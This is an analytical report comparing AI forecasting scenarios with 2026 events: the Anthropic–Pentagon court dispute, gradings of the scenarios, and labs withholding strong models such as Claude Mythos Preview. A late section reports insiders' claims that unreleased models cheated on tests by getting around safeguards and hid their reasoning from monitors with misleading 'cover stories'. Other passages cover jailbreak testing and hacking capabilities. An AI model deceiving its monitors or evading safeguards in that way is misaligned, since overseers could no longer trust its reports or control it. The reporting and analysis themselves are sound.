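On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had "ample support" to conclude that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, posed a risk covered by the 2018 act (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). It also held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had not exceeded his powers under the act or the Constitution.

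Formally, the two rulings can both stand. The government had told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions and that the two cases raised different issues, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The California case also covered the much broader measures of 27 February. But the same dispute lay behind both designations, and the courts differed most over how far to trust the secretary's judgement. Lin looked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none, while the majority in Washington left more of that assessment to the secretary.

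### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

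The point about notice may be one of its stronger ones. In August, in a case brought by the company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had applied a similar requirement to the government's list of "Chinese military companies". Before the government labels a company a security risk, it must disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Lin relied on that decision. The Pentagon could answer that it acted under a different law and during a war.

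Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to grant the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

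### A purge, an alliance or neither

FutureSearch compares the ban with OpenBrain's removal of "AI safety sympathizers" in the scenario's May 2027. It acknowledges that the scenario's purge targets individuals inside a lab, whereas the government acted against a whole company, but it sees the same political logic in both cases, with officials treating a commitment to safety as disloyalty. Hegseth's language in February 2026 supports this reading. He called Anthropic's position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and promised to replace the company with a "more patriotic service".

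The two cases otherwise differ. OpenBrain removes staff to prevent leaks. The Pentagon objected to terms that Anthropic's leaders had stated openly, and the ban did not require any lab to dismiss anyone. Anthropic's safety-minded leaders still ran a frontier lab, though with less access to government work. The ban is therefore not an early case of the prediction about staff, whose date has not yet arrived.

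The dispute is better evidence about the predicted alliance between the state and the leading lab. Unlike OpenBrain, Anthropic accepted an open conflict with the president over two contract clauses. It then obtained a court order within 17 days of suing. If Anthropic is the closest match for OpenBrain, the alliance had broken down by the time the scenario has the Pentagon expanding its contracts.

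OpenAI fits the prediction much better, as FutureSearch also points out. OpenAI kept good relations with the Pentagon and expanded its contract about nine months before the scenario's date.

Close competition between the labs helps explain why the government could treat them so differently. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is well ahead of its rivals, so officials who want the best AI have to work with it. Hegseth, by contrast, could tell Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. A government that can replace a lab within months loses little by punishing it, and a lab that refuses the government's terms knows that a competitor may accept them.

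Aschenbrenner's forecast was more accurate about the government's motive than about its actions. Hegseth denied "unelected tech executives" a say over the armed forces, and Aschenbrenner expected a government project for a similar reason. But in 2026 that concern led the Pentagon to drop one lab and buy more from another, rather than bring the labs together.

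## The first gradings of the scenarios, February to June 2026

At least five public gradings of *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* appeared between February and June 2026. They mostly scored predictions about how fast AI would improve and how much money AI companies would earn and spend. Few of the graded predictions were about secrecy, security or relations with the government, and the verdicts on those depended heavily on how the grader read the original sentence.

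### The AI 2027 authors grade themselves

In February the AI Futures Project scored its scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction it estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, which compares real progress with progress in the scenario over the same period. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, in the scenario the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

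The group reached its overall figure of roughly 65% by averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which it considered less central to tracking AI progress. This choice is reasonable, but it lowers the result by at least ten points.

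METR's time horizon for coding tasks received two scores. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the group's original published graph, which contained an error.

The multiplier affects predictions about conduct mainly by changing their dates. OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 depends on what the model can do, so slower progress should delay it. The scenario dates the decision to January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the decision to December 2027. At 75%, it moves to August 2027.

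The group also reviewed the scenario's text and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. It hardly discussed lab conduct, partly because the sections on 2025 contain little of it. The withheld model, SL3 and the defence contracts all come later in the story.

The group paid little attention even to the sentences in those sections about labs' conduct. In one, OpenBrain reassures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. The group commented on what models can do in hacking and biology, but not on what labs told officials. In another, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The group replied that AI was helping a lot with coding and less with other research, which is more about the models' abilities than the companies' priorities. It did correct the leading lab's advantage from 3–9 months to 0–2 months, which affects how long a lab can hold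 a model back before rivals catch up.

The closest thing to a score for internal deployment was the group's rating of how much AI speeds up a lab's own research, which it judged to be behind pace. Much of that shortfall came from the group lowering its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore only about as high as its original estimate for the start of the year. Both estimates were educated guesses.

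### Conduct enters the scoring

FutureSearch paid more attention to the labs' conduct in its April 2026 review. Its forecasters had contributed to the original timeline forecast and had expected slower progress than the scenario predicted. The review places lines from the scenario beside news reports but gives no overall score. Its author admitted being unable to measure how many details were right or how close they were. The parallels still helped persuade the author to move a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

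Two of those parallels concern the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. FutureSearch also predicted that labs would increasingly keep their best models from the public. It wrongly dated the scenario's line about defence contracts to early 2026. *AI 2027* places the line in late 2026, so the real contracts of July 2025 were further ahead of schedule than FutureSearch implies.

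An independent online tracker is more systematic. It divides *AI 2027* into 53 predictions and sorts them into six categories. In spring 2026 its author rated 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead of the scenario, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as too early to test.

The author counted 27 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, for a headline figure of 51%. The share rises to 61% without the nine predictions that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the 13 "emerging" ones as well. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26% of all 53. None of the six statuses is for a prediction that has failed. The worst is "behind", which suggests that the event is still coming.

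AI agents gather the tracker's evidence and draft its updates, at first monthly and later weekly. The author approves every change of status. Each prediction has its own page with the evidence for and against it and a note on what would change the verdict.

The tracker reported that predictions about safety, security and governance were coming true before those about capabilities. This seems to support the scenario's account of how labs and governments behave, but only one of the two main examples, the relationship between the Pentagon and the labs, is about behavior. The other, Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of unknown software flaws, is about a capability, though a dangerous one.

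The grade for the flaws also depends on which part of the story the grader compares them with. FutureSearch matched them with Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code, so by that comparison Mythos Preview was several months late. The tracker's author matched them with Agent-2, which appears in January 2027, and judged that the prediction had come true about a year early.

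### Two scorecards for Situational Awareness

Scorecards for Aschenbrenner's essays appeared in March and June 2026, both prepared with substantial help from AI. For the first, a person supplied the prompts and framing, Claude checked the essays' main claims against evidence from the web, and Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. For the second, Claude helped with the research and drafting, while the author directed the framing, reviewed the sources and took responsibility for the grades. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose behaviour the essays predict, so any verdict on how labs behave needs extra care.

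The two scorecards differ on Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake. In the March scorecard, it was his forecast that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. A reader objected that missing by less than a factor of two was not bad, especially before the date had arrived, and the scorecard's author softened the wording. In the June scorecard, it was his prediction that open-source AI would fade. The June author estimated that the best downloadable models were by then only three to six months behind the best closed ones.

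That second verdict also depends on how Aschenbrenner is read. He could have meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which remained true. The June author graded the broader claim because Aschenbrenner's case for treating model weights as state secrets depends on it. If good models soon become free to download, keeping the best ones secret only delays a rival by months.

Only one of the eight predictions on the June scorecard directly concerns the government's role, the forecast of a state AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The author graded it "open" because national security agencies were getting more involved, but no such project existed and the deadline had not passed. Of the other seven, the author graded three "on track", one "wrong" and one "open", and judged two too early to grade. The scorecard leaves out Aschenbrenner's warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China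 within 12 to 24 months, even though that period ended in June.

Readers of the March scorecard argued about theft. One counted it against Aschenbrenner that there was no known Chinese state attack on a lab's weights or secrets. Another replied that evidence of espionage might not have come out by then. The second reader has the better argument about secrets, since the theft of an idea may leave no trace.

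### One claim, two verdicts

The summary of January 2027 in *AI 2027* includes the line "Model kept internal; knowledge limited to elite silo". FutureSearch considers this a match for Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, but the comparison looks different when the line's two parts are scored separately.

| Part of the claim | In the scenario | Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
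| Which model | The leading lab's best | Anthropic's best | Yes, if Anthropic was the leading lab |
| Who can use it | The lab alone | Anthropic and about 40 outside organisations | No |
| Who knows what it can do | About 200 employees and 50 officials, plus Chinese spies | Anyone who reads Anthropic's published test results | No |
| When | January 2027 | April 2026 | Nine months early |

Two graders with the same facts could reach different verdicts on this claim. A strict grader would require every part of it to match. Mythos Preview fails on two parts, so it does not fulfil the claim early, and the verdict would be "not yet due". A looser grader would consider only whether the public could use the lab's best model. In April 2026 it could not, so the verdict would be "early".

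The loose reading is too generous, but its more serious problem is that the claim was already true when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 more than three months earlier but had not yet generally released it, so the public could not use OpenAI's strongest reasoning model. The claim would come true again whenever a lab announced a model before releasing it.

A better version of the claim would require the lab to withhold the model because it is dangerous. Mythos Preview meets that condition, since Anthropic cited its hacking ability, but o3 does not. The verdict would then be "early" for withholding and "not yet due" for secrecy. The claim would also need a minimum period, because otherwise a lab could fulfil it by delaying a release for a week.

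### Why the scores are hard to trust

A long story contains so many sentences, and a year of news so many events, that some will match even if the writer had no special insight. The best protection is to decide in advance what would count. The June scorecard did this in places. For instance, it stated that its "wrong" verdict on open-source AI would return to "open" if closed models led by more than about 18 months for two successive generations. A grader could also score a rival forecast on the same events. If someone who expected ordinary technological progress also predicted defence contracts for AI companies, the contracts would be weak evidence of which forecaster understood the labs better.

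Vague wording makes it easier to match a prediction loosely to events. *AI 2027* predicted that labs would update their models "frequently" instead of finishing them once. The AI Futures Project counted the more frequent model releases of 2025 as support. A reader of its blog, who had understood the sentence to mean retraining every day or week, gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The reader also asked how the group could grade the leading lab's advantage when it had not said which company was in the lead.

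Some predictions were already true when they were made. For example, the scenario describes OpenBrain training its models to follow a written specification of how they should behave. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that labs were already doing this when the scenario came out, and called it an easy prediction. Counting such predictions raises a forecaster's success rate but isn't evidence of foresight.

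Judging a claim from early signs before it is due makes sense for a quantity such as revenue, which has to pass through smaller values to reach a larger one, but much less sense for a decision. A lab's leaders may overrule their safety staff in October 2027 without having come any closer to doing so in 2026, so calling that prediction "on track" would mean little.

Giving credit for partial hits can also change the result considerably. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own short forecasts for the year ahead, counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. A narrative such as *AI 2027* leaves far more room for partial hits, because one sentence may combine a model, a motive and a date.

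The gradings are not independent of one another either. The tracker's author calibrates verdicts against the AI Futures Project's grading where possible, and the June scorecard draws on the March one. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent gradings would be.

### Later gradings, August to November 2026

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that OpenAI and Anthropic did not deserve the SL3 security rating that OpenBrain has by mid-2026 in their scenario. They did not think either company was yet secure against current AI agents, though they were unsure how to fit agents into RAND's scale. SL3 requires protection against disgruntled employees, and an AI agent with access to a lab's systems might do similar damage. They added that the labs might do better if the rating covered only model weights.

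Dean's original forecast set a separate standard for weights. The August verdict therefore applies a broader test than he proposed, and leaves open whether the labs met his narrower one. It is also in some tension with the tracker author's view that security predictions were running ahead.

Lifland and colleagues called the scenario's early 2026 section very accurate and its mid-2026 section "more of a miss". In the mid-2026 section, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into one project, but there was no sign that it had done so. They also raised their estimate of overall progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench.

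By November, reality was ahead of the scenario on at least one measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level their scenario reaches five months later.

Which claims should have come true by November 2026 depends heavily on which of these measures is used. At 75% of the predicted pace, November 2026 corresponds to about June 2026 in the story, when OpenBrain still sells its best finished model. Measured by AI-driven acceleration, it corresponds to April 2027, when OpenBrain has been withholding its best models for three months.

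Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) would place reality further behind the scenario. It compares the scenario's curve for the length of task an AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the scenario's tasks were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference probably comes from comparing tidy test problems with messier everyday research. But OpenBrain withholds its models so that it can use them for everyday research, so Naam's measure may better indicate whether a real lab has the same incentive to withhold its own.

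## Strong models withheld from the public, April to December 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stops releasing its best model in January 2027, describes it as dangerous and uses it for research. Anthropic did part of this nine months earlier, on 7 April 2026, when it announced its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and let only selected organisations use it because of its hacking ability. Unlike OpenBrain, Anthropic published a detailed account of the model's abilities, and two months later it released a comparable model to everyone. By autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing results from newer models that outsiders could not use, and many of their employees reportedly doubted that the companies could release these models safely.

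### Project Glasswing

Outside organisations got access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The total is therefore more than 50, and FutureSearch's figure of roughly 40 probably leaves out the launch partners. In early June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

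Anthropic paid for much of this work, committing up to $100 million in usage credits and giving $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a lab initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI's concern about GPT-2, in 2019, was a general one about what machine-written text might do, whereas Anthropic could point to a particular danger. Labs had kept research models to themselves before, such as OpenAI's olympiad model. What was new in April was that a lab documented its main new model in full and then did not sell it.

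Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, even later. It aimed to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's existence secret for about a month. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company confirmed the model's existence only after draft material leaked on 26 March. Anthropic's February risk report had discussed no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. Without the leak, the secret might have lasted until the announcement, 42 days after internal use began. The model's abilities must have appeared some time before 24 February, but the delay between then and disclosure was probably still shorter than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo considered typical.

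### What outsiders could check

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples, which the software's maintainers had already fixed. The first flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The second was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third example, the model combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

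Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that still needed fixing. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches the code. This let Anthropic record its findings publicly without helping attackers, though readers could not verify the total number of flaws until the details came out.

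*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

The fullest outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. It separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five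 months.

Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI thought part of this disagreement came from comparing different versions. Testers had run some comparisons on an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two companies' models.

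The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free usage, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which flaws mattered and raising fewer false alarms.

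Practitioners disagreed about the danger. Isaac Evans, the head of the software security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought officials had overreacted, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Epoch AI's findings partly support both views. Keeping the model from the public probably did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, since older models could help with that, but it denied them a much better tool for turning flaws into working attacks.

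### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. It gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

The general release came 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using it, so the release lag for this level of ability was at least three and a half months. That is longer than the lag for Claude Opus 4.6, which may have been under 73 days, but no longer than the lag for OpenAI's o3 a year earlier, which was at least 117 days. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take both new models offline. Public access resumed on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*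 (2026). Measured to that date, the delay was 85 days from the announcement and 127 days from the start of internal use.

These figures apply to coding, office work and most other uses, but not to hacking, because Fable 5's customers don't get that ability. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and the model's output. If they detect hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the hacking classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that a dangerous one would have to look very innocent to get through. It said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

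Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, but did not find one. UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not rule out such techniques, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much harm.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had changed course less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough. Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger in April, or it may have worked hard on the safeguards. In the month before the release, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on them. The release's design supports the second explanation, because Anthropic still kept the hacking ability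 from ordinary customers in June.

### Restricted versions at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, and two weeks later it offered vetted cyber defenders a version with fewer guardrails, GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). A source told Axios that the Cyber version was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

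| Restricted version | Who received it first | General version | What the general version holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5 | Security work that its stricter guardrails block |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Glasswing partners | Claude Fable 5 | Hacking, and most biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking abilities, 3 September | A small group of trusted testers | GPT-6 Astra for paying customers | Its strongest hacking abilities |

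GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking under its safety framework. That rating means the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity, and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed the launch to add safety tests.

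OpenAI had reason to be careful because two other models it was testing had been involved in a security breach over the summer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some development for two weeks afterwards, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*.

In 2025, Google planned to give its olympiad model to trusted testers first. This was a milder case, because the release involved an expensive mathematics model rather than a dangerous ability. In Project Glasswing, Google received access to a model that another lab had restricted.

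Dividing a model in this way withholds more of it from some users than from others. In July a programmer could use nearly all of Fable 5's ability, but a security researcher with the same subscription had to use Opus 4.8 for much of their work. In October Anthropic expanded a verification programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include its most capable models.

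Withholding a model that can hack protects software only until someone else releases one as capable. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, estimated in April that competitors might need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, according to FutureSearch. OpenAI released Astra just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for real flaws in a browser's code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On that test, OpenAI caught up slightly sooner than Graham's shortest estimate. Glasswing's partners had those months to repair their software.

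### Results from unreleased models

In the autumn, labs began to reveal strong unreleased models through the models' results. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited both as public signs of how powerful the unreleased models were.

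Mathematical results are unusually good evidence of ability because anyone with the training can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. But a single proof doesn't show how often the model failed, what the attempt cost, or whether the model is good at hacking or would deceive its users. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview for traits like these and published the results in April. Outsiders also can't tell from the label "research" version how close that Claude model was to one the company might sell.

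Some of these results may come from models that labs soon release. GPT-6 Astra helped solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics before OpenAI launched it. Such an announcement therefore proves that a model was unreleased at the time, but not that the lab intends to withhold it from the public.

### The report of 24 November

On 24 November Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

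The sources described two technical problems. First, a more capable model trained with reinforcement learning may find better ways to cheat on its tests, including by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers monitor models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story". If so, a clean test record would be weaker evidence that a model was safe.

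Some employees thought researchers could solve the problems, and others thought companies should stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies permanently and give outsiders only products built using those models, for example in science. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied having much stronger unreleased models or confirmed how much stronger they were.

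Mills had two dozen sources, so the account is unlikely to reflect only one person's grievance. But that is too few to establish how common these doubts are among the thousands who work at the two companies, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources on the debate over training new models worked outside the companies. Mills's report contains no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean a lead of several months or something much larger. Axios' headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", but some insiders in the story expect a solution.

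Even with these limits, the report is important evidence about secrecy. In April the public learned about Mythos Preview's dangerous behaviour from Anthropic's own documents, but in November the information about newer models' alleged behaviour came from unnamed employees.

### Safety, advantage, cost or publicity

The safety explanation fits the events of April to June well. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could repair the software it put at risk, and later blocked the same hacking ability in the public version. Anthropic also accepted drawbacks it could have avoided. Fable 5's safeguards also blocked legitimate work, and some business customers would dislike Anthropic's new policy of keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help detect attacks.

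Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all build competing models. This suggests that protecting a commercial lead was not its main aim. But the three companies could use the model only for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's own staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's April risk update. Whether or not Anthropic wanted the advantage, the restriction made it the only company able to apply the model to AI research for a few months and kept competitors from distilling the model's other abilities.

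Serving cost was a constraint, but labs can manage it without withholding a model. Mythos Preview was expensive, and Fable 5 cost 60% less per token. Anthropic still expected demand for Fable 5 to be hard to predict, so it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and charge for use after that. Higher prices and a gradual rollout would have been enough to ration Mythos Preview too. Cost can't explain why the company selected organisations that maintain critical software, but it may have made the decision to restrict access easier, since few customers would have paid $125 per million tokens for everyday work.

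*Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read model announcements as advertising aimed at customers and investors, and criticises commentators who repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos with little analysis. The advice is sensible, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is a memorable way to advertise it. However, independent tests supported Anthropic's claim about the model's ability to write exploits, which mattered most to the decision to withhold it. Some of the attention was also unwelcome, as by early May the White House was considering rules on how labs release new models.

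Publicity probably explains more of what happened in the autumn. A lab that solves a famous problem gets credit immediately, without having to make the model cheap, polished or safe enough for millions of people. Anthropic was also going public on the stock market, so it had an audience of investors. But publicity does not explain why a lab that announced such a result had yet to release the model. Cost, unfinished testing and the safety concerns that Mills reported could all be reasons, and the public record does not show which mattered most.

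### How close this came to the scenario

*AI 2027* limits knowledge of Agent-2's "full capabilities" to a small group, but does not plainly state that the model's existence is secret. Announcing a model's name or one impressive proof would therefore not contradict the scenario, but publishing the model's dangerous abilities would. Anthropic published those abilities for Mythos Preview.

OpenBrain also withholds its best model for longer than Anthropic did. It still hasn't released Agent-2 by May 2027, and that summer the public gets only the weaker Agent-3-mini. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the full underlying model with some uses blocked. Like OpenBrain, Anthropic had a rival catching up once GPT-5.5 came out, but it attributed the timing of its release to better safeguards.

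The companies also cite different dangers. Anthropic was worried that outsiders would use Mythos Preview to attack software. Keeping the model from the public reduces that danger, even if Anthropic's own staff use it heavily. OpenBrain cites its models' ability to speed up AI research, which safety researchers fear mainly because of what happens when a lab uses such models internally. Withholding the models from the public doesn't reduce that danger, which is why the scenario treats OpenBrain's explanation as a pretext. Anthropic's heavy internal use of Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence that its concern was insincere.

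The danger described in November is closer to the one OpenBrain faces. If a model deceives the people who monitor it, the lab's own staff and systems are exposed first, as Anthropic's reply acknowledged. A lab that kept such a model from customers but used it freely for research would be acting much as OpenBrain does. Mills reported that employees were debating a policy of internal use only, but did not report that either company had adopted one.

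Withholding thus came earlier than predicted, but in April it was done openly, and for most uses it ended within three months. The secrecy was predicted for January 2027, which has not yet arrived. Stix and colleagues forecast, without giving a date, that labs would keep more of their most advanced systems internal. Mythos Preview gives this forecast some support, because Anthropic replaced it without ever selling it to the public. But Anthropic did sell a model about as strong, so the public waited only a few months for most of Mythos Preview's abilities.

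## What governments were shown and could stop, April to December 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs the White House on Agent-2 in February 2027 but does not tell the British government, and by October a committee that includes federal officials oversees its models. By early December 2026, real labs had let American and British testers examine some unreleased models. No federal law required the labs to do this, and no official had a vote on how a lab used its own models.

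The US government did have cruder powers. Its export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline for almost three weeks, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents and testimony. Meanwhile, the heads of the leading labs asked for slower development, and President Trump told AI companies to police themselves.

### Which models the testers saw

CAISI, the testing centre within the American standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

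Labs often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. The results can therefore reach defence and intelligence officials like those OpenBrain briefs in the scenario, though through a more routine process.

NIST did not name the unreleased models. The best-known unreleased model in early May was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to government organisations before announcing it in April. Others may have been ordinary products a few weeks from launch. The announcement is good evidence that officials saw some models before the public did, but it does not show that any lab handed over a model it meant to keep for itself. The total of 40 may also include models already on sale, since the agreements cover those.

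OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from British testers by counting only release to outsiders as deployment. The American agreements may leave a similar gap, because NIST describes them as covering models "before they are publicly available". A lab could use a model for its own research for months, then replace it without ever releasing it, and keep its promise without showing the model to government testers. The full agreements may be stricter than the announcement, and a lab can also submit a model voluntarily.

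Britain was better informed in 2026 than AI 2027 predicts it will be in May 2027, though that prediction is not yet due. UK AISI published its own results for Mythos Preview, which the British public could not use, and it also tested safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. However, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to dozens of outside companies, so the model might have counted as deployed even under OpenBrain's narrow definition of deployment. The unreleased research models behind the autumn's mathematical results would be a harder test of the labs' openness, and NIST's announcement came too early to cover them.

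### The order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, but he rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

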